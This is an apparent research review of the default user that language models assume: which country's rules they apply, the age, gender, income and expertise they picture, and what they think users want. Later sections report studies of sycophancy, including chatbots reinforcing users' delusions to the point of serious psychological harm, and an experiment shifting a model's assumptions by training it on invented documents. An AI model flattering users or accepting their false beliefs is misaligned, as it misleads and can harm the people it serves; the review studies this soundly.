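The first factor measures how often a model relies on a single country, and the second measures which country it relies on when it does. In English with no added prompt, American-developed models relied on a single country only 30.4% of the time, but in 95.9% of those cases the country was the United States. For Chinese-developed models, the figures were 25.6% and 63.0%.

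Across the three conditions, GPT-5.4 used American rules in 25.0% of its English answers and Gemini 3 Flash in 53.9%. GPT-5.4 may assume the United States less often, or it may just hedge more, and these rates alone don't show which.

It also matters to users, since a small change in instructions can make a model answer for its default country. A person who reads "rules vary by country" and replies "just give me the number" is giving roughly the same instruction as the single-answer condition. Asking for brevity doesn't seem to be enough, since the instruction to be direct and concise barely changed the share of single-country answers for American-developed models and lowered it for Chinese-developed ones.

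In Chinese, the single-answer instruction unexpectedly reduced the Chinese-developed models' use of Chinese rules from 61.7% to 46.1%. Answers tied to no country, which the instruction still allows, rose from 17.8% to 47.2%.

### Facts that differ from place to place

In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) tested which country models assume in 12 languages. They put together 44 short questions, such as "What is the national emergency phone number?", and bilingual annotators translated them and supplied the correct answers for 49 combinations of language and country. The researchers then asked 32 models the questions without any other context.

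An American answer to a question in another language can also be the correct local answer. In the study's data, for example, the legal drinking age is 21 in both Indonesia and the United States. The score for US bias is therefore the observed share of American answers minus the share expected from such coincidences. Over the 11 languages other than English, responses contained the American answer 50% of the time, against an expected 26%, which gives an average score of 0.24. Scores for individual models ranged from about zero (Falcon 3) to 0.42 (Grok 4).

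This seems to conflict with Wang and Suresh's finding that models almost never used American rules in Chinese. Much of the conflict probably comes from the scoring. Mor-Lan and colleagues count a response if it offers the American answer anywhere, even in a list. For example, when asked in Korean for "my" international phone code, one model said it depended on location and listed the codes for Korea, the US and Canada, and Japan. That response counts towards the 50%, even though the model did not assume the user was American. In 17.5% of responses, models needlessly gave the American answer alongside a correct local one. In another 8.7%, they favoured an option that was valid both in the US and in some country where people speak the language of the question. Only 6.5% of responses replaced the local facts altogether. For example, when asked in French when "the constitution" was signed, one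 model gave the date for the American constitution.

The scores also depend on how often a model hedges. In 18.2% of responses, the automated judge found no concrete answer that matched its list, and models that gave concrete answers more often scored higher for US bias (a correlation of 0.80). The ranking of models stayed broadly similar after Mor-Lan and colleagues excluded the responses without a matching answer.

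Within a language, models favoured the larger countries. In English, the United States was over-represented, while South Africa, New Zealand and Australia were under-represented. In Spanish, the US, Spain, Mexico and Argentina were over-represented, while countries such as Honduras and Bolivia were under-represented. Countries with ten times as many speakers scored only 0.19 higher on average, on a scale where 1 means neutral representation, and population explained about 41% of the variation. Some of this bias is sensible, because the neutral benchmark gives every country equal weight even though Mexico, for example, has many more Spanish speakers than Honduras. A model that has to guess between the two should usually choose Mexico.

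### Everyday questions

Okite, Misra and colleagues (2026) show in *LUCid* that models can suit an answer to the user's country when they are told which country it is, so a lack of knowledge about other places isn't the main problem. They gave four models questions such as "which of our banks has the best interest rates?" and assigned each fictional user a country. Without information about the user, the answers suited that country between 7.6% and 11.2% of the time. When the prompt supplied the country, the figure was over 99% for every model.

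When Okite and colleagues looked at what the models had assumed, most answers fitted the US or another Western country. The low scores alone couldn't show this, because they depend on which countries the researchers assigned, and an answer covering several countries could count as a miss. Hints about the user's country worked less well than stating it directly. One user discussed the *Dictionary of Canadian Biography* and volunteering "here", then asked for the best law school "in the country". GPT-5.4-mini had that conversation in its context but suggested Harvard, Yale and Stanford.

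Even a location cue doesn't always override the default. In *DiSCo* (2026), a test of cultural preferences covering 12 countries, six models mostly chose British or American options when given no context. With a location cue, their choices matched the intended country only 43% to 57% of the time.

Assuming the wrong country can be dangerous. Wroclaw Medical University's *AI in Mental Health Crisis* describes a test of how chatbots responded to a person in crisis. Most gave American emergency numbers when they weren't given the person's location, and only just over half could give the right number when they were.

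*WILDSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the problem arises in real use, using 3,077 English questions that people had put to chatbots. A model acting as judge first checked whether each question contained a sign of the user's country, such as "Medicare" or "NHS". When a question had no such sign, the answer failed if it presented American agencies, laws or dollar amounts as though they applied everywhere. It passed if it clearly labelled that information as American or included advice to check local rules.

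GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed about 9% of the time on average. This rate can't be compared directly with the 74.5% in the legal audit, because many real questions, such as which foods are high in protein, have the same answer everywhere. Letting the models search the web raised the average to about 13%. On factual questions, Claude's rate rose from 10.6% to 21.0%, while Gemini's fell from 14.2% to 9.1%.

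These rates are rough because the rule was hard to apply. Two annotators reached a kappa of only 0.28 on this criterion, and 0.40 after discussing their disagreements. One answer to "Tell me the easiest way to make the most money" recommended Craigslist and DoorDash. The researchers present it as an example of US bias, but someone else could reasonably consider those suggestions just illustrations.

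### Does the model picture an American reader?

An answer can contain American facts without being written for an American. Units of measurement help distinguish the two, because a writer addressing an American would convert distances into miles. In *On Generalization across Measurement Systems*, Bui, Park and colleagues (2025) asked seven open-weight models in English for distances and prices without specifying a unit. Every distance for cities in Germany, Russia, China and Japan was in kilometres, while 73% of those for American cities were in miles. Food prices were always per kilogram in countries that use kilograms and per pound in the United States.

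The models used units that matched the place in the question, with no sign that they assumed an American reader. They gave 80% of answers about national income per person in US dollars and only 17% in the local currency, but international statistics usually give these figures in dollars whatever the reader's country. In both cases, the models seem to have reproduced the way people normally write about the subject.

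These habits still disadvantaged people who wanted another unit. When the researchers asked Llama 3.3 70B for food prices per pound in countries that use kilograms, its accuracy score fell from 57% to 29%. Making large models reason step by step removed most such errors but made the answers longer. A figure for national income in Eritrean nakfa could cost up to 300% more to produce than the same figure in dollars.

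Another test compares a model's answers with and without a stated US location. If the model already assumes the US, the answers should differ little. *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (2026) applied this test to medical questions, with 30 answers per condition. In English, adding a US location raised the share of answers recommending an emergency room from 30% to 40%, which was not a significant change. The share rose from 20% to 96.7% in Chinese and from zero to 46.7% in Japanese.

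The small change in English is consistent with the model assuming an American user, but the other figures weaken that explanation. If the model already assumed an American location for English questions, it should have given similar advice for Chinese questions that stated one. Instead, it recommended an emergency room more than twice as often for the Chinese questions. Perhaps the combination of Chinese and an American location suggested a different sort of patient, such as a traveller without a doctor nearby.

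### Where the default comes from

One explanation is that models learn which words and institutions appear together. English text about "income tax" often mentions the IRS, so the IRS becomes a likely continuation even when the question names no country. Wang and Suresh note that much English web text comes from American settings and that only about 8% of Llama 3's training text was in languages other than English. Chinese text about tax would tend to mention Chinese institutions in the same way. This would explain why the language of the question mattered more than the developer's nationality, and it fits the results on units. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) found a parallel pattern: American English had an advantage over British English in training data, in models' output and in tokenizers, the programs that split text into pieces for a model. The tokenizers split British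 forms into more pieces.

This is the best-supported explanation, but the evidence is mostly correlational. A direct test would change the training text and keep everything else the same. In the closest thing to such a test, *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) examined the values of AceGPT-7B, which its developers had trained further on Arabic text, and found no shift towards Arab values. The paper attributes much of the apparent Western bias to the ten-question English survey, so the result is weak evidence about which country's tax rules a model would use.

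The amount of text in a language doesn't closely predict a model's values either. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) compared models' values with those of local people and of Americans. All six models leaned towards American values in English, five did in Dutch, three in Danish and none in Portuguese. If a shortage of local text fully explained this lean, it should have been stronger in Danish than in Dutch, because Danish has far fewer speakers.

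Human feedback could also be responsible, since raters from the same country may not notice when an answer assumes that country. Mor-Lan and colleagues compared models before and after *instruction tuning*, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The score for US bias rose in every model family. But the tuned models also listed more answers per question, and this increase correlated at 0.95 with the increase in the bias score. Tuning may have taught the models to mention more countries, usually including the US, without making them more likely to assume the user is American. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the raters from that of written examples, because instruction tuning includes both.

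The remaining possibility is that companies add hidden instructions or location data to the user's question. Wang and Suresh say their audit can't separate this from the other causes, but they ran Llama-3.1-8B and both Qwen models on their own machines, where no provider could add anything. Llama used American rules in 49.4% of its English answers and 2.2% of its Chinese ones. Qwen3.5-9B used Chinese rules in 68.3% of its Chinese answers and 3.3% of its English ones. Hidden localization therefore isn't needed to produce the pattern, although it could strengthen or weaken it in commercial products. Comparing the same open-weight model run locally and through a company's service would show by how much.

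## What age, gender, income and expertise does the default user have?

The most direct evidence comes from *Contextualized Evaluations*, which measured which users GPT-4o's answers suit when the prompt says nothing about the user. The answers from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, best suit a Western adult who is young or middle-aged, has a middle or high income, and knows the basics of the subject.

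The researchers started with 23,935 questions from five benchmarks. For each trait, such as age or income, they had GPT-4o pick out questions where the trait mattered to the answer but the wording didn't reveal it. GPT-4o then answered up to 1,000 of these questions per trait without any information about the user. A second model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, rated from 1 to 5 how relevant each answer would be to each kind of user. For age, it gave separate ratings for children, teenagers, young adults, middle-aged adults and seniors.

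The average ratings leaned towards the groups above, and the answers suited people with a basic understanding better than they suited experts. The paper compares this pattern to the over-representation of WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) populations in psychology research. The Western lean also fits the American default that other studies found with English questions about law and tax.

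These findings depend on how well Gemini judged the answers. To check this, the researchers had people rate answers to 25 questions for each of three traits and calculated how closely the ratings followed Gemini's order. The correlation was 0.65 for age, 0.53 for culture and 0.28 for income, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The age result therefore has reasonable support, but people and Gemini agreed only weakly about which answers suited richer or poorer users. The check didn't cover expertise, so that finding depends on Gemini's judgment alone. The paper calls the overall bias "potential".

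A low rating for seniors could also mean that GPT-4o is bad at writing for seniors, whoever it assumes is asking. Even when the prompt stated the user's traits, Gemini's ratings of the adapted answers differed between groups, and age and gender were among the traits with larger differences. Comparing each group's ratings with and without the stated traits would help separate the two explanations. If stating "I'm 80" greatly improves the answer, the default answer was probably meant for someone younger. If it barely helps, GPT-4o may not be able to write a much better answer for an 80-year-old.

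Model judges also seem to assume a default user. When they saw the questions without details about the user, they preferred Gemini 1.5 Flash's answers to GPT-4o's by 53% to 39%. With those details, they preferred GPT-4o's by 54% to 46%, although the answers were the same. Human raters' preferences hardly changed.

### Asking the model who is asking

A blunter approach is to show a model a question and ask who wrote it. *DAIQ* (Panda, Patel and colleagues, 2025) did this with 18 models and 212 questions, such as "How do I improve my credit score?", after removing any that contained names, pronouns or cultural references. For each question, the model had to choose between male and female, Black and White, low and high income, urban and rural, and low and high education. This measures who the model assumes it is addressing, but it relies on what the model states when asked, not on how it answers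 the question.

GPT-4.1 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok 4 guessed almost every time, while GPT-5 almost always declined. Most models guessed male more often than female. Nearly all guesses about race were White, nearly all guesses about location were urban, and guesses of high income and high education were far more common than guesses of low. Models generally guessed education, income and location more often than gender or race. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, guessed the asker's education for over 95% of questions but rarely guessed gender or race. Changing the temperature barely affected the pattern.

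The guess that the user is highly educated is consistent with GPT-4o's preference for readers with only basic knowledge, since someone can have a degree and know nothing about mutual funds. Together, the two results suggest that the default user is an educated newcomer to the subject, the reader many explanatory web pages are written for.

The models' explanations relied heavily on stereotypes. They associated technical or analytical wording with men, and care, teaching or planning with women. One model guessed that a woman had asked "What should I know before going on a cruise?" because the question showed advance planning. The models treated male users as the default, or "unmarked" in linguistic terms. They often gave no reason for guessing a man, or a vague one such as "statistically common", and more often gave a specific reason for guessing a woman.

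The high response rates are less informative than they look, because the prompt offered no "unknown" option and told the model to decide on the best ones. When Panda and colleagues added "Unknown" and warned against stereotypes, guesses about gender and race almost disappeared, and most of the remaining guesses were that the user was highly educated. Which groups the model chose when forced to guess is therefore more useful than how often it guessed. Those choices still partly reflect the topic, since a question about cruises is some evidence that the asker can afford one. DAIQ therefore measures something between the default user and the user inferred from a cue.

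Panda and colleagues also tried to show that these guesses affect answers. For questions that GPT-4.1 Mini had attributed to men, its ordinary answer had an average distance of 0.93 from the answer it wrote for a man and 0.96 from the one it wrote for a woman. They found similar small differences for two other models and concluded that the models were silently personalizing. But if these are cosine distances, two answers to the same question had almost nothing in common, whereas the printed examples cover much the same points. Values around 0.95 would be normal for cosine *similarity*, but then the ordinary answer would be closer to the one written for a woman. Until someone clears this up, the experiment is weak evidence that the guesses affect answers.

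### The listener and the role

The default persona Tan and Lee described combined the traits of a speaker, which the model played, and a listener. Their detailed results separate the two by listing the pair of descriptions that changed each model's dialogue least.

For age, that pair was a middle-aged person speaking to another middle-aged person in three of the five models. For race, it was a white person speaking to another white person, also in three. Gender was less consistent, with a man speaking to a man in two models and a woman speaking to a man in two others. The paper's summary describes the default persona as male, which fits the listener fairly well, but the speaker was as likely to be female.

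The listener result is the more relevant of the two to the default audience, but it is still indirect evidence, and small distances remain ambiguous. The paper discusses detailed results for only one model, Google's Gemma 2 9B, and there the speaker's traits affected the dialogue more than the listener's did. Experiments that only assign the model a persona may therefore be weak evidence of whom it addresses.

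In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) gave five models 826 sets of answers to a personality questionnaire and asked them to describe the person behind each set. The invented people had an average age between 28 and 32, typically had jobs requiring a good education, and mostly lived in large American cities, while their gender depended on the model.

| Model | Female | Male | Non-binary | White |
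|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 90.8% | 9.0% | 0.1% | 88.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.8% | 8.9% | 3.2% | 62.0% |
| GPT-4o | 25.7% | 44.8% | 29.2% | 99.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22.0% | 77.9% | under 0.1% | 99.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

All five models worked from the same questionnaires, so the differences come from the models. The shared features are harder to interpret because GPT-4o had filled in the questionnaires while simulating a group of young people, most of them women, and its answers could contain traces of that group. In any case, a model that imagines a 30-year-old accountant in Chicago when asked to invent someone doesn't necessarily write its tax advice for that person.

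### Whose judgements do models reproduce?

In another group of studies, models rate texts and researchers check which people give the same ratings. The results show whose ratings a model reproduces, not whom it addresses, though they are often reported as "default demographics".

*Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (Schäfer, Combs and colleagues, 2024) had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate the offensiveness of 1,500 online comments and the politeness of 3,717 emails, both on five-point scales. It then estimated how human raters' traits affected the distance between their ratings and the models'. On offensiveness, the models' ratings were about 0.2 points further from Black raters' than from white raters', and the distance grew by about 0.01 points with each year of a rater's age. On politeness, the racial gap was about 0.15 points and age had no effect. Gender had no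 significant effect on either task.

The models' politeness ratings were also 0.34 to 0.57 points further from the ratings of people who hadn't finished high school than from those of other education groups. But only 76 of the 11,151 politeness ratings came from that group, and the differences among the remaining groups were much smaller, so this is weak evidence that the default user is educated.

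Schäfer and colleagues also asked the models to rate the texts as particular kinds of people, which tests the role a model plays. Adding a non-binary identity changed GPT-4o's offensiveness ratings by 0.29 points on average, compared with 0.18 for a male identity and 0.20 for a female one. The difference didn't appear for politeness. Irrelevant details, such as a star sign or a house number, sometimes changed the ratings as much as demographic details did. The researchers concluded that neither model had a clear default persona.

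Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, extended the comparison to 23 open-weight models and added a third task, rating how intimate a tweet is. They read off the probability the model gave to each of the five possible ratings and compared it with the spread of ratings in each human group. Their similarity score is

s = 1 − EMD / 4

where EMD, the *earth mover's distance*, is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other, multiplied by the number of steps it moves. If a model always answered 2 and everyone in a group answered 3, the EMD would be 1 and the similarity 0.75.

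Averaged over the three tasks, every model was closest to people with a college degree. Most were also closer to white raters than to Black or Asian ones. The average gap between white and Black raters was 0.089 for base models, which have only learned to predict text, and 0.047 for versions tuned to follow instructions. The gap between men and women was less than 0.01. Base models were generally closest to the oldest raters and most tuned models to the youngest, which suggests that tuning can change whose judgements a model reproduces.

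The agreement between the two studies is less impressive than it seems, because both took their comments and emails from the same dataset, *POPQUORN*. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023) introduced this dataset, which contains ratings from a sample of Americans chosen to be representative by sex, age and race. Black participants in that sample tended to rate the same comment as more offensive, and the same email as more polite, than other groups did.

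Occhipinti and colleagues found that Black raters' average offensiveness rating, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.052 above the overall average, while white raters' was 0.018 below it. A model that simply gave the average American rating would therefore look closer to white raters. White people supplied about three-quarters of the ratings in Schäfer and colleagues' sample, so the average mostly reflects their ratings. Some of the "white default" may just be a tendency to match the majority, though this still leaves Black raters less well represented.

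These judging defaults still matter for the evidence about GPT-4o's audience, because Gemini 1.5 Pro did the rating. If it shares the tendencies found in other models, its ratings may reflect a college-educated rater's idea of what a poor or elderly user needs.

### When grammar requires a gender

English usually lets a writer avoid choosing a gender. *ProText* (2026), a test of how models handle gender when rewriting texts, includes several cases where models avoided the choice. For example, when Gemini summarized a message from someone buying a present for a husband, it wrote "the customer" and "their husband" and didn't infer that the buyer was a woman. Avoiding the choice takes more effort in many other languages.

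French traditionally uses masculine nouns, called masculine generics, for mixed groups and for people of unknown gender, so *un athlète* can mean an athlete of either sex. *Man Made Language Models?* (Doyen and Todirascu, 2025) gave six models 10,000 French instructions that didn't concern any particular person. On average, 39.5% of the answers contained at least one masculine generic. Among answers that contained any noun for a person, the figure was 73.1%. Neutral words such as *personne* appeared in 10.7% of answers, and other forms of inclusive writing were rare.

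The models used masculine generics much as people do when writing French, though perhaps slightly less often. These made up an average of 61% to 64% of the nouns for people in two sets of human answers, compared with 56% to 60% in the models' answers. Doyen and Todirascu cite experiments in which French and German readers took masculine plurals to refer mainly to men, even for jobs usually associated with women.

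These nouns mostly describe third parties, so they don't show that a model assumes a male user. A sentence like "an athlete must train regularly" can refer indirectly to the person asking for training advice, but the study didn't separate such cases.

A better test would use a language that marks the gender of "you". As *Gender Aware Spoken Language Translation Applied to English-Arabic* (2018) explains, most Arabic second-person verbs can show whether the listener is male or female. For example, the verb in "you are playing" has a different ending when the listener is a woman. A chatbot giving advice in Arabic must therefore keep choosing a gender for the user or find wording that avoids the choice.

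Published counts of how often chatbots address users as male or female in languages like Arabic are hard to find, although the experiment would be simple. A researcher could ask for advice in Arabic many times and count the replies that use masculine forms, feminine forms or neither. The prompts would have to avoid words that reveal the speaker's gender, such as some adjectives after "I". The researcher would also need to compare the results with human replies, since a masculine "you" might be a grammatical habit and not a guess about the user.

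Developers can change the grammatical gender in a system's output without settling what the default should be. *User-Centric Gender Rewriting* (Alhafni, Habash and Bouamor, 2022) describes a system that rewrites Arabic sentences so that the grammatical gender for "I" and "you" matches each person's preference, and uses it to correct the output of a commercial translation program. The system needs those preferences first, and a chatbot usually doesn't have them at the start of a conversation.

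The evidence doesn't support one gender default for all models. When asked to guess the asker's gender, most models lean male, but Gemini 2.5 Pro guessed female for 82 questions and male for 57. The people that models invent can be almost all women or all men, depending on the model, and ratings of offensive comments show no gender default. These tests measure different things, so their results don't necessarily conflict. The guesses about the asker are the most relevant here because they concern the person addressed, but the prompt required models to choose a gender.

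### Comparing the default with real users

None of these experiments compares the user a model assumes with the people who use it. *DAIQ* counts every guess as an error, and *Contextualized Evaluations* compares groups without weighting them by how many people in each use GPT-4o. A comparison would need usage figures for the same product, language and period, with counts of messages as well as accounts, since a few heavy users can send a large share of the questions.

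People asking about pensions are probably older than people asking about homework, so a default age that matches the average user could be wrong for both groups. It is better to compare the default user with the mix of people who ask each kind of question.

As with country, guessing male and female in the same proportions as a model's users would spread its errors more evenly between men and women without reducing them. In *DAIQ*'s comparison of answers, GPT-4.1 Mini had guessed male for 157 questions and female for 53, or about 75% to 25%. If half of the people asking were women and the guesses were unrelated to their actual gender, the model would be right half the time, the same as if it guessed male and female equally often.

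Expertise is different because overestimating it does more harm than underestimating it. An expert who gets a basic explanation of distillation can skim it or ask for more detail, but a beginner who gets a technical one may not understand enough to know what to ask next. A developer could therefore reasonably choose a default user who knows less than the average real one.

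## What does a model assume the user wants?

A model's default audience includes an assumption about what the user wants as well as who the user is. Two people of the same age, country and education can both ask a chatbot "Is my cover letter OK?", one hoping for corrections and the other for encouragement before sending it. A model that doesn't ask which they want has to guess or write something in between.

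A model's default assumption about the user's purpose is harder to isolate than its assumptions about country or age, because almost any message gives some evidence of what its writer wants. Studies of purpose therefore mostly measure what the model infers about the user from the message. The default appears in how the model resolves whatever the wording leaves open.

Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, edited what models had inferred about a user's intentions and found that this changed whether the models refused the same harmful request. Most research on assumed purposes, though, concerns *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to affirm users instead of assessing their case.

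### Getting a model to state its assumption

In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) suspected that models affirm people too readily because the models assume people want reassurance. Their method, Verbalized Assumptions, has models write down their assumptions before replying.

In the open-ended version, the model lists its "top three possible mental models" of the user, each with a name, a description and a probability, and then replies. One user asked whether it was wrong to ignore reserved parking signs at supermarkets. GPT-4o assigned a 50% probability to the user being frustrated with the signs, 30% to wanting justification and 20% to rebelling against social norms.

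In the scored version, the model rates the user from 0 to 1 on nine dimensions and explains each score. Five are kinds of support taken from psychology, and Cheng and colleagues added four that they thought were related to sycophancy. They expected high scores to have these effects:

- More sycophancy: the user wants validation, emotional support, companionship or a sense of belonging, is right, or knows more about the situation than the model.
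- Less sycophancy: the user wants objectivity, information and guidance, or practical help.

They tried the prompts on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several Llama and Qwen models, using six sets of messages. Three sets were personal: 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?" whose authors were in the wrong, and 800 messages about conflicts with other people. The other three were trivia questions, questions that take a false belief about cancer for granted, and ordinary chats from the WildChat collection.

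For the personal messages, "seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in the open-ended assumptions. It appeared in 12% to 16% of outputs, depending on the set, and in 28% of GPT-4o's outputs for the Reddit posts. The top phrase for WildChat was "creative writing".

The average scores are more informative, because they also show what else the models thought people wanted.

| Messages | Validation | Emotional support | Information and guidance | Objectivity |
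|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Requests for advice | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Conflicts | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Cancer questions | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Trivia, question only | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| WildChat | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.74 | 0.58 |

The models gave information high scores everywhere, and for personal messages they gave validation high scores too. So they assumed that people with personal problems want comfort as well as information. Just adding a correct guess to a trivia question ("I think it's...") raised the validation score from 0.16 to 0.57.

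Annotators who read the same messages agreed moderately well with these scores. For the largest models, agreement was about 0.72, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the annotators were also guessing from the text, and nobody asked the original writers what they had wanted.

The assumed purpose can also change during a conversation. Cheng and colleagues used language models to score eight very long chats from six people who had suffered serious psychological harm as a chatbot reinforced their delusions. Scores on the dimensions expected to increase sycophancy rose as the chats went on when GPT-4o and Gemini did the scoring, but fell when Llama 70B did. Some of the rise may reflect a real change in what the users wanted. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) describes how people who begin by looking for information can slide into emotional exchanges.

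### Does the assumption produce the flattery?

Cheng and colleagues connected assumptions with behaviour by having a model rate each reply from 1 to 5 on three kinds of sycophancy: emotional validation, indirectness (suggesting rather than telling) and acceptance of the user's framing. Replies were more validating when the model had given emotional support a high score (an average rank correlation of 0.62). Replies accepted the user's framing more when the model had scored the user as right (0.47).

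A correlation like this could arise just because sad messages get both high scores and kind replies. So the researchers trained linear probes, which are simple formulas that predict each score from a model's internal activations. They then steered two Llama models by adding a probe's direction to the activations as the models wrote their replies. This should strengthen or weaken one assumption without changing the prompt.

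Steering mostly worked as expected. Strengthening the assumptions expected to increase sycophancy made replies more validating and more indirect. Strengthening the assumption that the user wanted information made replies less validating and slightly more likely to challenge the user's framing. The emotional support assumption gave the clearest result, with validation rising steadily for all seven probes. The assumption that the user is right was much less reliable, and significantly increased acceptance of the user's framing for only three of the seven probes. These tests measure how consistently a score rises with steering, so even a perfect correlation can accompany a small change.

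Contrary to the hypothesis, steering towards a user who wants objectivity made replies more indirect, significantly so for six of the seven probes. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a model steered away from objectivity becomes more opinionated and therefore more direct. The scoring may also contribute, because the judge counted phrases like "You might want to try" as indirect, and balanced advice often contains them. But the scoring can't be the whole explanation, since steering towards objectivity also made models worse at resisting false beliefs in the trivia and cancer questions. Perhaps models associate objectivity with presenting both sides, even when one is wrong.

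For the validation score, the judge rated how emotionally validating a reply was, without considering whether the user deserved validation. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) argues that warmth and empathy aren't sycophantic unless the reply also sacrifices sound judgement. By that standard, part of the steering effect is only a change in tone, not sycophancy.

Still, steering assumptions seems to be a good way to reduce sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues also steered with probes trained directly on sycophancy. This reduced sycophancy about as much, but lowered an automatic quality score by more than 50% in the worst case, compared with about 10% for steering assumptions at the strengths they used. They take this as a sign that assumptions mediate sycophancy, but acknowledge that the directions might instead capture related features of the language.

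A later experiment complicates the link. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-32B on invented articles, reports and forum threads that gave different accounts of why people use chatbots. They gave each copy 300 requests for advice and had it state its assumptions before replying. The copy trained on stories of exploitative users was more likely to assume that people wanted validation, yet its replies were the least sycophantic. In one message, a woman asked whether it would be wrong not to help her husband negotiate a car repair. The original model described someone "seeking emotional balance", while this copy described someone using the task "as a tool for emotional leverage". Perhaps a model flatters users only if it assumes both that they want approval and that they mean well.

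The same work gives direct evidence that a model's assumptions about users' purposes can come from its training text. When documents about exploitative users made up just 1% of the training text in this extra stage, the model endorsed their account of users 64% of the time, compared with 13% after training on web text alone. News stories and company reports about how people use chatbots could therefore affect what later models expect of their users.

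### When the user is wrong about a fact

Steering the model's assumptions had only small, inconsistent effects on the trivia and cancer questions. Cheng and colleagues point out that changing an assumption can't supply medical knowledge a model lacks. Another possibility is that agreement with a false statement depends less on what the model assumes the user wants than on how reliable a source it assumes the user is.

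In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested this on four models from OpenAI and Anthropic. They took multiple-choice questions that the models could otherwise get right, added a claim that a wrong answer was correct, and varied who made the claim. The models followed an apparently credible outside source far more often than they followed the user. In another test, they told the model either that the user would see its answer or that only a private grader would. The user's mistake shifted answers towards the wrong option by a similar amount in both cases, which is hard to explain if the model is mainly trying to please its reader. However, models followed an unsupported claim from the user more often than the same claim from a neutral third party, so the user did have some special influence.

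Myra Cheng, Robert Hawkins and Dan Jurafsky make a related argument in *Accommodation and epistemic vigilance* (2026). Epistemic vigilance is the checking people do before they believe what someone tells them. According to Cheng and colleagues' summary of the paper, models assume by default that the user is a reliable source, and prompts that weaken this assumption reduce sycophancy.

"Accommodation" here is a term from pragmatics, the study of meaning in context, and not from Giles's theory. It means accepting something that a speaker has taken for granted. If a colleague says "I have to pick up my sister", listeners who didn't know about the sister accept that she exists. This is usually sensible, but it becomes dangerous when someone asks "How long must I avoid sugar to starve the tumour?" and the model answers with a number of weeks. Without copying the user's style, a model could still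 accommodate the false belief that avoiding sugar starves a tumour.

Making models less trusting can also make them reject correct suggestions. In tests by Shapira and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggested answer 21% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. Half of the suggestions from credible sources were correct, but Opus 5 adopted only 27% of them, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5.

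### Do people want the same from a chatbot as from a friend?

Cheng and colleagues propose that a model learns to assume people want validation because it is trained on conversations between humans, where a question like "I didn't mess that up, did I?" is often a request for comfort. If people want something different from a machine, that assumption is wrong. The researchers call this difference the human–AI expectation gap.

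Crowdworkers read statements that implicitly sought validation. One group said whether the asker was primarily seeking informational, esteem or emotional support. The other group imagined putting the statements to an AI system and said which of the three they would primarily expect. Esteem or emotional support made up 94% of the first group's choices and 58% of the second's. For 50 of the Reddit posts, the shares were 68% and 54%. For statements that plainly asked for information, about four-fifths of the choices in both groups were informational.

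So people seem to distinguish between human and artificial listeners. But 58% is still a majority, so if a model could give only one kind of reply to these statements, offering some comfort would match more of the stated expectations than offering only information.

The survey also asked the first group what somebody else was *seeking* and the second what they themselves would *expect*. People may expect only information from a ticket machine, even if they would like something else. The models' scores came from a prompt about what the user "is seeking", which is closer to the first group's question, so it isn't surprising that the scores resembled that group's answers.

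Cheng and colleagues ran a second comparison that avoids most of this problem. Annotators rated 90 messages on all nine dimensions, with the messages described either as a "message" or as a "user message to an AI". They gave higher ratings for information and practical help when the message was described as being to an AI, but the researchers don't report a matching fall in ratings for validation or emotional support.

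Another problem with making people choose one kind of support is that if a smaller share choose comfort, a larger share must choose information. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* by having 228 people describe a real situation of their own and rate how important each kind of support would be. People valued emotional and esteem support much more from someone close to them than from an AI (differences of 0.77 and 0.64 standard deviations), but valued information about equally from both. This supports the gap, but suggests that it exists because people want less comfort from an AI than from someone close to them, rather than more information.

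People may also say they want one thing and choose another. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people talk to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did were more likely to say it understood them best or was easiest to talk to.

That preference suggests another explanation for the models' assumptions. Shapira and colleagues review evidence that people, and the automated raters trained on their choices, tend to rate affirming answers higher. Training on those ratings could teach a model to validate users even if its training data contained no conversations between friends. Both explanations could be true, and the survey can't separate them because it didn't vary how a model was trained. Comparing one model's stated assumptions before and after feedback training could begin to do so.

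### Does the stated assumption drive the answer?

When a model writes "this user is seeking validation" and then validates the user, the statement may reflect an assumption that would have shaped the reply anyway. Writing the statement may also have shaped the reply, because a model's next words depend on what it has already written. Cheng and colleagues found that asking for scores first could make the replies more sycophantic than usual, so at least some of the link between the stated assumption and the reply comes from asking.

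The scored prompt also mentions validation. The open-ended prompt doesn't, so the frequency of "seeking validation" in answers to it is more convincing. In simulated conversations, eliciting the assumptions separately from the replies produced similar trends. But this only shows that the stated assumptions are fairly stable, and the model might still not use them in an ordinary reply.

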